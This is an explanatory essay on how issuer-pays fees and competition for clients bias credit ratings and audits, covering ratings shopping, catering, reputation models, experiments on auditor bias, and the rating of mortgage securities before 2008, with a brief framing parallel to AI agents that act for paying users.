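# How competition for paying clients weakened credit raters' and auditors' duties to outsiders, and what follows for AI agents

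## How raters and auditors are paid, and what they owe to outsiders

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and an audit firm judges whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The client that hires and pays the rater or auditor is usually the company being examined. Outsiders, such as investors, banks, suppliers and regulators, rely on the resulting judgement without having hired, paid or instructed the firm that made it. AI agents that bargain or report for a paying user put other people in much the same position as these outsiders, and the long record of raters and auditors offers some evidence of how competition for clients affects this arrangement.

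### One bond issue and one audit

A manufacturer that wants to borrow $500 million by selling bonds agrees a fee with one or more of the three large rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009) reports that in early 2008 S&P charged corporate borrowers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed on most deals, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, the fee on $500 million would be $212,500. Agencies typically charge a smaller fee each year after that, and frequent borrowers can negotiate.

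The manufacturer then gives the agency's analysts access to its books and its unpublished plans and forecasts. A committee at the agency decides on a letter grade, which the agency publishes for free. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, for default, and each step, such as from BBB+ to A-, is called a notch. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, notes that S&P grades the probability of default, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much lenders would lose in a default. A pension fund that has never dealt with the agency reads the grade and decides whether to buy the manufacturer's debt, and at what interest rate. If a grade one notch higher lowered that rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the manufacturer would save $500,000 a year, more than twice the upfront fee.

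Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the borrower pays the agency that rates its debt. An agency may also rate a borrower that never asked for a rating. It earns no fee for these unsolicited ratings and bases them on public information.

The same manufacturer needs an auditor every year. Its board's audit committee picks a firm and signs an engagement letter setting out the work and the fee. The auditors test the records and then argue with management over the estimates, which require the most judgement. The U.S. Supreme Court described one such estimate, the reserve a company sets aside for extra tax it may owe, in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), a case about the auditor of the oil company Amerada Hess. To decide whether the reserve is big enough, the auditor goes through the books, the tax returns and the case law, asks managers about their more aggressive tax positions, and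 often works out a worst case. A reserve that is too small overstates the year's profit. The audit firm then signs its opinion, and the company files it with the accounts, where anyone can read it.

### Why agencies stopped charging readers

Credit rating began as a publishing business. In 1909 John Moody published a manual grading American railroad bonds and sold it to investors. By 1924 three competitors had followed him, also selling to investors. No rule required anyone to buy the manuals or follow them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that Moody's first grades still moved bond yields and narrowed the gap between what better and worse informed traders knew.

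Investors who buy ratings can pass them on to others who haven't paid. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show in a theoretical model that charging investors is efficient if agencies can stop this free-riding, and that otherwise the market produces too few ratings. By the late 1960s, high-speed photocopiers had made free-riding easy. S&P decided in 1968 to charge municipal borrowers. For bond ratings more generally, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, date Moody's switch to charging issuers to 1970 and S&P's to 1974.

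The photocopier story is plausible, but White writes that the reasons for the switch have never been thoroughly explored. White also offers a second explanation, compatible with the first. By then banks and insurers needed a rating before they could hold a bond, so borrowers needed it too and had reason to pay. In 1968 a *New York Times* reporter asked Brenton Harries, an S&P vice president, whether fees from issuers might create a conflict of interest, and Harries said no.

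Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, so Jiang and colleagues could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds under different payment models. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's; once it charged issuers, they rose and the difference vanished. The rise was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was sharper, which suggests bias. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies adopted issuer-pays, they predicted default more accurately and in a more timely way, relative to agencies that charged investors, and it attributes the higher ratings to better information. Both findings could be true. Agencies consider a borrower's unpublished information only when the borrower pays, and that information might justify a better rating, especially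 for weak borrowers about whom the public knows little. It is less clear why the information would justify a better rating more often when the fee is larger.

Charging investors creates its own conflicts of interest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) points out in a staff report that an influential subscriber may already own a bond and want an upgrade, or may be about to buy it and prefer a lower rating with a higher yield.

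### Why ratings matter even to investors who distrust them

Regulators also came to rely on ratings. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals." On S&P's scale, the lowest investment-grade rating is now BBB-, and the highest speculative rating is BB+, one notch below. State insurance regulators later wrote ratings into their own rules, and pension regulators did the same in the 1970s.

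In 1975 the SEC wanted securities dealers to hold more capital against riskier bonds. To specify whose ratings counted, it created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). SEC staff included S&P, Moody's and Fitch because their ratings were already used nationally, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The SEC published no formal criteria for admission for three decades, until a 2006 statute required it to set up a registration process. There were ten NRSROs at the end of 2024. Agencies register separately for each class of debt. Egan-Jones (2026), a small agency registered to rate financial institutions, insurers and corporate issuers, announced in August that the SEC had declined to add asset-backed and government securities. The SEC says registration is not a "seal of approval", and by law it may not regulate the substance of ratings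 or the methods behind them.

Now suppose the manufacturer's bond gets BBB-, and an insurance company's own analysts think this is too generous. The insurer cannot ignore the grade. Under a 2004 rule of the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, the NRSRO's rating converts into an official designation that helps determine how much capital the insurer must hold against the bond. If the analysts are right, the rule lets the insurer hold less capital than the risk warrants, which some insurers will see as a reason to buy. A sceptical investor with no such rule to follow still has to consider how the rating affects other investors. A cut to BB+ would oblige some holders to sell and bar others from buying, so the price would fall whether or not the cut was sound. White makes the same point about the 1930s. Once banks had to obey the manuals, other traders wanted to know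 the ratings in them, because those ratings determined which bonds the banks could buy.

Private contracts also add to the demand for ratings. Many fund guidelines and bond indices name the agencies whose ratings they accept, usually the big three. Congress told federal agencies in 2010 to remove ratings from their rules. But the Progressive Policy Institute observed that the Federal Reserve again tied eligibility to NRSRO ratings when it set up a programme to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic.

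### What an audit opinion asserts, and who picks the auditor

In an audit opinion, the auditor states that the accounts, taken as a whole, fairly present the company's financial position and results under the accepted accounting rules. Many readers think the opinion covers more than this. The auditor does not certify every figure or say that the company is well run or its shares worth buying. Unlike a rating, which is a forecast about repayment, an audit opinion is mostly about a year that has already ended.

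In *Arthur Young* the Supreme Court set out four kinds of opinion.

| Opinion | What the auditor is telling readers |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are a fair presentation under the accounting rules. |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair apart from a stated departure or uncertainty. |
| Adverse | The accounts are not a fair presentation. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not learn enough to reach a conclusion. |

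A listed American company has fewer options than the table suggests, because the SEC does not accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion on the accounting. The company has to fix the accounts or find an auditor who sees the matter differently. The auditor can also add a warning to an otherwise clean report. The most important such warning is the going-concern opinion, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, generally over the next year. Managers dread it because lenders who read it may become less willing to lend.

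Formally, the auditor works for the shareholders. In Britain they appoint the firm by a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States, a committee of independent directors has appointed the auditors of listed companies since 2002, and most companies then ask shareholders to ratify the choice. In practice, shareholders nearly always approve the only firm proposed, and the finance staff, whose figures the auditors check, often have considerable influence over which firm is proposed and how much it is paid. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a polemical piece from the campaign group POGO, calls this a fundamental conflict of interest because the auditor has every motive to keep the company happy. Few auditors would dispute that the incentive runs in that direction.

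### What outsiders can claim

American accountants' code of conduct requires members to serve the public interest and auditors to be independent of the client both in fact and in appearance. Formal rules for rating agencies came much later. American law now requires rating agencies registered as NRSROs to keep written policies for managing conflicts of interest, and bars the people who work on a rating from selling the agency's services or owning the client's securities.

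The most sweeping statement of the auditor's duty comes from *Arthur Young*, a case about whether the Internal Revenue Service could see an auditor's notes. While reviewing Amerada's tax returns, the agency found $7,830 in questionable payments and opened a criminal investigation. It demanded the notes that Arthur Young, the company's auditor, had made on its tax reserve. Such notes identify the weak spots in a company's return, and Amerada told Arthur Young not to hand them over. An appeals court protected the notes, reasoning that companies would confide less in their auditors if the tax authorities could read them.

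The Supreme Court unanimously refused to give auditors' working papers the protection that lawyers' papers have. A lawyer's papers are protected because the lawyer is the client's loyal representative, with a duty to present the case in the best possible light. The Court held that an auditor has a "public watchdog" function and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. It also expected companies to remain candid, because an auditor who thinks management is holding something back cannot give a clean opinion, and a sensible company would not risk losing one to hide a tax position.

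None of this gave investors a right to damages from a careless auditor, and the leading cases on that question mostly favor auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied thirty-two copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares relied on it to lend the company money, which it lost. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let a fraud claim go forward and said that gross carelessness could be evidence of fraud.

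Britain's House of Lords reached a similar conclusion in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical company, and then taken it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The judges held that the statutory audit exists so that shareholders as a body can supervise the managers, and that the auditor owed no duty of care to outside investors deciding whether to buy shares, or even to existing shareholders deciding whether to buy more.

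A good argument for these limits is that an auditor earns one fee and cannot price the risk of being liable to every stranger who might read the accounts. But audits exist in large part for those strangers, so it is odd that the people to whom the auditor owes allegiance under *Arthur Young* often cannot recover when the auditor is merely negligent. Some American states later allowed more outsiders to recover for negligence, and federal securities law gives investors certain separate claims.

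Rating agencies also defended themselves by describing their ratings as opinions. White thinks they prefer that word because it makes them sound like a body that the First Amendment, the US constitution's free-speech guarantee, should protect. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defended that position in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, arguing that a rating is presumptively protected speech, just as a product review or a business article is. John Coffee, a Columbia law professor quoted in Above the Law's *Floyd Abrams, Wall Street* (2009), replied that no sponsor pays for a newspaper's editorial page, and that the issuer's payment turns a rating into commercial speech, which gets weaker protection.

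Courts began to move towards Coffee's view in cases about structured finance, meaning securities backed by a pool of loans and divided into slices that bear losses in a fixed order. After the failures of 2008, a Manhattan federal judge let investors proceed with a suit against Moody's and S&P over notes backed partly by subprime mortgages. A Yale law professor quoted in Claims Journal (2009) thought the plaintiffs had found a weakness in the agencies' main defence. Gaillard and Waibel, in *The Icarus Syndrome*, argue that the agencies had enjoyed a "quasi-immunity" until then and have since lost it. Coffee seems to have the better argument, at least for ratings that decide how much capital a bank or insurer must hold, because it is hard to see such a rating as just another opinion in a public debate.

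### Certifiers and advocates

The Supreme Court's contrast between auditors and lawyers applies well beyond accounting. Everybody knows that an advocate speaks for a client. A judge therefore discounts a barrister's praise of the defendant, but the barrister is no less useful to the defendant for that. A client pays a certifier, such as an auditor or a rating agency, for a judgement that outsiders will believe, and the judgement loses its value once they conclude that the certifier is on the client's side. The Court made this point about auditors in a footnote, saying that if investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate, the value of the audit "might well be lost".

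A certifier's customers often want some advocacy from it as well. Patterson (2014) states in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* that the issuers who pay for ratings want higher ratings, not more accurate ones. This is slightly overstated, since a sound borrower gains from an accurate agency that can tell it apart from a weak one. Even a weak borrower wants its inflated rating to come from an agency that investors believe, unless it only needs the rating to satisfy a capital rule. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that the firm was driven by preserving its track record, which he called "our bread and butter."

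## How competition for clients can bias a judgement

A rater that depends on its track record, as McGuire said Moody's did, has good reason to be honest. Competition for clients can still bias published judgements in two ways. A client can collect several honest judgements and publish the most favourable, which economists call shopping. Or a rater or auditor can relax its own standard to win or keep the client, which is called catering. Concern for its reputation may stop a firm from catering, but it does little to prevent shopping, because a rater whose honest opinion happened to suit the client has done nothing wrong.

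### Shopping among honest raters

Suppose several honest agencies are willing to rate the manufacturer's bond, and each is as likely to rate it too high as too low. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two ratings in three fall within a notch of the truth. If the manufacturer hires one agency and publishes whatever grade comes back, investors can take that grade at face value and be right on average. If it approaches two agencies and publishes only the higher grade, that grade will be 0.56 notches too high on average. The bias grows with each additional agency the manufacturer approaches.

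| Ratings sought | Average error of the highest rating, in notches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Most of the damage comes early. The second opinion adds more bias than the sixth to the tenth put together.

A regulatory threshold makes shopping for ratings more tempting. Suppose the bond deserves BB+ and the buyers need BBB-, one notch higher. A single agency has about a 16% chance of rating it at least one notch too high, but the chance that at least one of three agencies does is about 40%. Requiring two published ratings reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the manufacturer approaches three agencies and drops the lowest grade, the remaining two are on average 0.42 notches too high.

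Real agencies study the same accounts with similar methods, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is one half, every figure in the table shrinks by about 30%. This makes investors less exposed to shopping but more exposed to mistakes that all the agencies share.

An investor who knew that the manufacturer had approached three agencies could subtract 0.85 notches from the published grade, but investors usually see only the grade itself. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that a lot of rating shopping went on, and added, "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes the remark as evidence for a model of the industry that allows for both shopping and catering.

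Investors who have to guess how many agencies a borrower approached will misjudge some borrowers. If they assume that every borrower approached three, a borrower that approached ten still gains about 0.7 notches. A borrower that approached only one loses 0.85 notches for shopping it didn't do, and will probably shop next time. Investors can sometimes work out which ratings are missing. Bolton and colleagues noted in an earlier draft that a corporate bond with two ratings would always have them from S&P and Moody's, so a bond rated by only one of those agencies would look odd. The inference is much harder in a market that accepts ratings from any two of several agencies.

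Ratings shopping also depends on disagreement between agencies. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, note that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet the upward bias appeared only in the years before the financial crisis. Payment alone does not explain that delay. In their model, an issuer sees several unbiased ratings, discloses only the most favourable and then auctions the asset. The agencies nearly agree on simple assets, so the issuer gains little from another rating, but they differ enough on complex ones to make shopping profitable.

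The bias in the table likewise grows in proportion to the spread of the agencies' errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a notch, the best of three ratings is on average 0.42 notches too high, and with a standard deviation of two notches it is 1.7 notches too high. Approaching another agency takes time and effort, so an issuer may not do it until the likely gain is large enough. Shopping could therefore start quite suddenly as assets became more complicated, even if no agency became less honest. But the theory depends on buyers who fail to allow for the missing ratings, whom Bolton and colleagues call a naive clientele.

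### Catering, and why a second agency may not help

Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, but bad ones sometimes do. An agency can examine the investment and form a private view, which is right more often than not. Investors would buy one unit of even a bad investment at the right price, but they want a second only with solid evidence that the investment is good. An accurate rating therefore benefits society by letting people put more money into good investments.

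The agency first posts a fee, then forms its view and proposes a rating, good or bad, to the issuer, who pays only if it decides to publish. The SEC had found this arrangement to be typical. The issuer sets a price, and investors look at the price and any published rating before deciding how much to buy. Some investors are trusting and take the rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their own pay hardly depends on the result. Others are sophisticated, and allow for how the agency makes its money.

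In this model, issuers never pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency with an unfavourable view can earn its fee only by hiding that view. Doing so puts its future business at risk, because if the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency misled them and, if it did, ignore its ratings from then on. Suppose the agency's unfavourable view is right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults a quarter of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $10 million. Its expected loss from inflating the rating is 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $2 million, so it will inflate the rating if its fee is above $2 million and tell the truth if the fee is below that. Bolton and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat extreme" to assume that a default exposes the lie. In practice, investors struggle to tell a dishonest rating from an honest mistake, so the expected loss is smaller.

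Adding a second agency can make published ratings less reliable, even if both agencies are honest. Suppose that 50 of 100 investments are good and each agency is right 80% of the time. A single agency would approve 40 good investments and 10 bad ones, so 20% of the investments it approved would be bad. Two agencies working independently would both approve 32 good investments and 2 bad ones, and would disagree about 32 others, half of them bad. Investors who saw every report could buy a second unit only of the 34 investments that both agencies approved, about 6% of which are bad. But when the agencies disagree, the issuer publishes only the favourable report. Trusting investors therefore treat 66 investments as good, although 18 of them, or 27%, are bad.

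Sophisticated investors also lose out. They can infer from a lone good rating that the other agency's was unfavourable, and they would buy one unit at a price that reflected this. But the issuer sets the price for trusting buyers, and sophisticated investors buy nothing at that price. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one honest agency always serves the market better than two.

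The result requires enough trusting investors that an issuer with one good report out of two finds it worthwhile to sell only to them. Together with the model's other conditions, this implies that trusting investors make up more than half the market. That seems unrealistic where most buyers do their own analysis. The assumption fits better where capital rules or fund guidelines oblige buyers to go by the published grade, because those buyers behave much like trusting investors whatever they privately believe.

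The comparison also changes if the agencies differ in honesty. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings. An agency that rates everything as good does more harm than having no ratings, because trusting investors buy too much of everything and sophisticated investors stay away.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rival has two opposing effects on an agency's incentive to inflate ratings. It reduces the fee the agency can charge for an inflated rating, since a second good rating impresses investors less than the first, but it also reduces the future profits the agency puts at risk. When they extend the model to two periods, so that the reputation cost is the second period's profits, the two effects cancel out exactly, and a single agency and a pair of agencies inflate under the same condition. Their case against competition therefore rests mostly on ratings shopping.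 They see support for it in the decline of corporate rating quality as Fitch grew, and they argue that upfront fees and compulsory disclosure would together remove both inflation and shopping.

The model also predicts that catering will be worst in booms. More investors then take ratings at face value, which raises the fee that an inflated rating can command, and fewer investments default, which lowers the chance that investors will catch the agency. An agency also has less to lose near the end of a boom than at the start, when it can expect years of lucrative business. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, also predicts that ratings will be less accurate in booms than in recessions, using a model in which the value of a reputation rises and falls with the economy. It includes competition for staff as another cause, since analysts have better offers elsewhere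 when times are good. Bolton and colleagues' model also implies more ratings inflation for large and frequent issuers, because an agency has more to gain from pleasing them.

Instead of going to another agency, an issuer with a bad rating may be able to divide the investment into a safer slice and a riskier one, improve the safer slice until it just qualifies for a good rating, and keep the rest. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the agency grades the safer slice honestly, but the restructuring still wastes money because its only purpose is to get trusting investors to buy a second unit that isn't worth it to them. This harsh verdict on structured finance follows partly from leaving out investors who have a good reason to want a safer slice.

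The effect of competition depends largely on whether the client sees the judgement before paying for it. In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, summarised in Lee and Schantl's *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings* (2018), a company must buy its certificate before it knows what it will contain. A certifier without rivals then reveals little and keeps all the profit, while competing certifiers may reveal everything they know for a minimal fee. Competition in this model is good for outsiders. Audits are closer to this arrangement than ratings are, because a company engages its auditor before the work begins and cannot publish audited accounts without an opinion. An auditor's temptation to favour the client comes more from the prospect of next year's fee than from this year's.

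In Lee and Schantl's model, competition between rating agencies also makes financial reports less reliable. An entrepreneur first publishes a financial report, which may be false, and then buys ratings if they are favourable. An agency without rivals charges so much that it captures the whole benefit of a good rating. Rival agencies have to charge less, so the entrepreneur keeps more of the gain from obtaining finance and has more reason to falsify the report that attracts lenders. The result suggests that cheaper ratings could make other information less reliable, though it hardly justifies letting a monopolist overcharge.

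### When the fear of losing trust is enough

S&P told the SEC in 2002 that its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence", in evidence quoted by Bolton and colleagues. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler had explained the logic of such claims in 1981, for any product whose quality buyers discover only after paying. A firm has reason to keep up its quality as long as it would lose more from a ruined reputation than it would gain from cheating. This holds only if the firm earns something extra from its good name, because a firm that only just covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave.

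A simple version of the condition shows what matters. Suppose an agency can gain an amount G this year by inflating its ratings. Its reputation brings in a rent of R a year, which is the profit it would lose if outsiders stopped trusting it. It values a dollar next year at d dollars today, a dollar in two years' time at d × d, and so on. If outsiders discover the inflation after k years and desert the agency, it loses R in year k+1 and in every year after that. Today those losses are worth

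R × (d^(k+1) + d^(k+2) + d^(k+3) + …) = R × d^(k+1) / (1 − d).

Outsiders may never find out, or they may find out and stay. If p is the chance that they discover the inflation and leave, then inflating pays when

G > p × R × d^(k+1) / (1 − d).

For example, an agency might gain 2 by inflating a rating, with a 20% chance of being discovered and deserted, a discount factor of 0.9 and no delay before discovery (k = 0). If its reputation rent is 2 a year, the expected loss is 3.6, so it stays honest. If competition halves the rent to 1, the expected loss falls to 1.8 and inflating becomes profitable, even though the agency's staff are as scrupulous as before.

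Delayed discovery can have the same effect. If the rent is back at 2 but discovery is ten years away, the expected loss is only about 1.3. In this example, honesty is still the more profitable choice with a delay of five years, but not with six. Many corporate bonds run for ten years or longer, and a generous rating may do no visible harm until the next recession. In the meantime, the agency can also give other clients generous ratings, which adds to its gain.

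The people who decide on ratings may care less about future profits than the agency's shareholders do. A manager who expects to change jobs in a few years, or whose bonus depends on this year's revenue, has little stake in the agency's profits a decade from now. If that manager's discount factor is 0.8, the expected loss in the first example drops from 3.6 to 1.6, and inflating the rating looks worthwhile to the manager even though it would be bad for the shareholders.

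Competition weakens reputation only when it cuts the rent by more than it cuts the gain. In the example, the rent fell while the gain stayed at 2. If competition had halved both, the agency would have compared a gain of 1 with an expected loss of 1.8 and stayed honest. The two effects cancel in Bolton and colleagues' two-period model for the same reason.

Competition can give a rating agency a reason to inflate its ratings. Suppose a borrower needs some rating to sell its bonds at all, and only one agency can supply it. The agency can give an honest BB+ and still collect its fee, so it gains almost nothing by inflating. Once there is a rival, the borrower can threaten to switch, and an agency that refuses to inflate could lose the whole fee, plus the fees on the borrower's later bonds. Auditors face a similar incentive when they bid below cost for the first year's audit, a practice called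 low-balling, because they need the later years' work to make a profit.

The chance of discovery, p, is probably the hardest term to raise. Even accurately rated bonds sometimes default, so an agency can blame bad luck, and that excuse is hard to disprove. Suppose 1% of an agency's A-rated bonds should default within five years, but 2% do because the agency inflates its ratings. Among 100 such bonds, the evidence of misconduct would be one extra default. Investors would need a much longer record to be confident that the agency had lowered its standard, and by then its methods, staff and owners might all have changed.

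### Whether rivals make reputation more powerful

The best counterargument is that outsiders can punish a bad rater only if they have somewhere else to go. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, develops this point for firms in general. In Hörner's model, some firms are inept and always do poor work, while others can do good work if they make a costly effort. Customers pay in advance and see only whether the result was good, not whether the firm made the effort. Even a firm that does make the effort sometimes fails.

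A monopolist in this setting eventually stops trying because it knows its customers will keep paying. After a long run of good results, they are convinced that it is one of the able firms and blame any failure on bad luck. The economist Bengt Holmström had made this argument earlier, and it applies well to an agency with a century of history.

When a firm has rivals, customers compare it with the alternatives rather than asking whether it is good enough. In the equilibrium that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single disappointing result because other firms have had none. Able firms therefore make the effort every time, but bad luck still drives out some careful firms.

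Hörner also explains how the reputation rent can survive competition. New firms charge low prices, and firms that keep their customers can charge more as their record lengthens. Competition holds a newcomer's expected profit over its whole life to zero, but an established firm still expects future profits that it has reason to protect.

In the inflation condition, rivals raise p, the chance of discovery and desertion. In the earlier example, competition had cut the rent to 1 and the expected loss to 1.8, so a gain of 2 was enough to tempt the agency. If rivals also raise p from 20% to 30%, the expected loss becomes 2.7, which is more than the gain, and the agency is honest again.

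Whether this works for ratings and audits depends on whether the people harmed by bad work can take their business elsewhere. In Hörner's model they can, because they chose the firm and paid it. But an investor who loses money on an overrated bond never hired the agency and has no fee to withhold. The investor can disregard the agency's future grades or demand a higher yield on bonds that carry them. If enough investors do so, borrowers will find that the agency's ratings no longer save them money and will hire a rival that investors believe. The agency therefore loses clients only after a delay, and only if investors keep track of which agency was wrong.

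Investors bound by capital rules may also be unable to stop using an agency that inflates its ratings, and a borrower that wants a rating to sell to those investors has no reason to switch to a more respected agency. In that part of the market, the agency's excess profits come from the rules, and inflating ratings does not put those profits at risk unless the regulator acts.

Meanwhile, the client can leave for its own reasons, and faster. A borrower knows at once that a proposed rating disappoints it, and it can go to a rival, just as Hörner's dissatisfied customers can. The agency learns from the loss to be lenient. Competition thus gives both investors and clients more influence over the agency, but the client acts on the rating within days, while investors may need years to learn that it was wrong. Hörner concludes, however, that where customers are poorly informed and firms have limited,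 costly control over quality, "competition per se is unlikely to make a difference." Hörner's argument probably applies best to sophisticated investors who are free to ignore ratings and who buy often enough to compare agencies.

A good reputation may itself give a rating agency a reason to inflate its ratings. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model a single agency whose reputation develops over time, to test whether concern for reputation is enough to keep it honest. They find that reputation can go through cycles in which the agency rates accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to collect fees for inflated ratings. The incentive to be honest is weaker when the agency earns more of its income from complex products. A record of accurate ratings therefore doesn't guarantee that later ratings will be accurate, because the agency may have been building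 the credibility that makes an inflated rating worth buying. The inflation condition omits this effect because it treats G as fixed, whereas an issuer will pay more for a favourable rating from an agency that investors trust.

Mathis and colleagues study an agency without rivals, so competition cannot explain the cycles they find. The cycles are a reason to be wary of protecting an agency from rivals. Protection would preserve the agency's reputation rent, but it would also preserve the trust that the agency might one day exploit, and investors would have no other agency to consult if it did.

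### Bias that needs no intent

The models of catering all describe a rater that knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, think most professionals are sincere. They describe a process of "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually while the professional remains convinced that each decision is justified. An accounting estimate usually gives an auditor some reasons to accept it and some to reject it, and an auditor who wants to keep the client looks harder for reasons to accept it.

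Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgement shifts with the identity of the client. They recruited 139 full-time auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read five invented cases about questions to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as when to record revenue or how to treat research costs. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. All the auditors then judged whether the company's proposed accounting complied with the rules and what the right accounting would be.

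Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly (p = 0.081). Moore and colleagues had also suspected that auditors would be more compliant if they had to accept or reject the company's figure before giving their own, but the order of the questions made no detectable difference.

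Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the treatment was very weak. The participants had no real client, no fee and no relationship to protect, and they didn't have to defend their answers. They also had reason to be cautious, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". This may partly explain why approval rates were so low in both groups. The cases were designed to push the limits of acceptable accounting, which may also have lowered them.

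The experiment had no neutral group, so we cannot tell whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's advisers too strict. Either way, whether accounting complies with the rules should not depend on who is asking. The experiment alone also cannot establish that the bias was unconscious, since some auditors may have knowingly given the answer they thought their role required.

Moore and colleagues addressed that question in their second experiment, with 112 volunteers who were not auditors. Each group of four consisted of the buyer of a company, its seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents publicly reported what the company was worth, for use in the negotiation, and then each gave a private estimate that only the experimenter would see. Their instructions were to make this estimate as impartial as possible, and an agent earned an extra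 $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Agents could also bet on their accuracy, doubling the bonus if they came within $1.5 million.

The agents' private estimates were biased in a way consistent with their public ones, even though slanting a private estimate could only cost them money. Agents who were merely playing a part should have given an unbiased figure in private. In a third experiment, which varied how close the agents were to the people they represented, acting as an advocate again distorted later attempts at impartial judgement. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

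The bonus was small, and nobody's career depended on the answer. The agents had also just argued for one side in public, and people tend to remember the arguments they have made and adjust their beliefs to match. The experiment therefore resembles the situation of an audit partner who spends weeks persuading a company that the firm will be helpful and then has to judge its accounts. It is less like the situation of an analyst who never meets the client or discusses fees.

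Auditors' judgements seem to depend on whom they feel answerable to, as well as on money. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, in which auditors who felt answerable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt answerable to others in their own firm. An audit firm might therefore reduce the bias by changing whom its staff have to satisfy, even if the client still pays.

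Sincere bias weakens the protection that reputation offers. The inflation condition assumes that someone weighs the gain from a lenient judgement against the expected loss, so a larger penalty makes honesty more likely. An auditor who sees nothing wrong with the judgement does not weigh the two. The penalty may still lead the firm to add reviewers or turn down risky clients, but it will not make the auditor less certain.

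Competition can also bias judgements without changing any auditor's mind. Suppose some auditors are honestly relaxed about borderline estimates and others are honestly strict. If companies keep the relaxed auditors and replace the strict ones, the relaxed auditors will end up with more of the work and more of the promotions. Each of them could truthfully deny ever bending a judgement for a client. This is why Moore, Tetlock and colleagues advise scepticism when auditors vouch for their own independence.

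## Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Mortgage securities met most of the conditions under which the models predict biased ratings. They were complex enough for honest analysts to disagree about, they sold in a boom, and a few banks brought the agencies much of the work. Moody's and S&P rated thousands of these deals between 2004 and 2007, and in July 2007 they began downgrading hundreds of them. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), over 90% of the subprime securities (those backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued with a AAA rating in 2006 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade by February 2010.

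### From a pool of loans to a AAA rating

An investment bank, the arranger, put together a pool of mortgages worth, say, $1 billion. It sent the rating agency a spreadsheet listing each loan's size, its location, the borrower's credit score and the loan amount as a share of the house's value. It also sent a draft structure, which set out the tranches, the order in which they would bear losses, and which were meant to be rated AAA.

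An analyst ran the spreadsheet through the agency's model. The model compared the loans with past mortgages to estimate how many would end in foreclosure and how much each foreclosure would cost. It then calculated how large a cushion the AAA tranche needed beneath it to absorb losses. With a 30% cushion, $700 million of the pool could be rated AAA.

Arrangers wanted a small cushion because investors accept a lower yield on AAA securities. Cutting the cushion from 30% to 25% would allow another $50 million of securities to be rated AAA. If buyers accepted a yield one percentage point lower on that amount, the arranger's side of the deal would save $500,000 a year. S&P generally charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage security, so the size of the cushion mattered far more to the arranger than the price of the rating.

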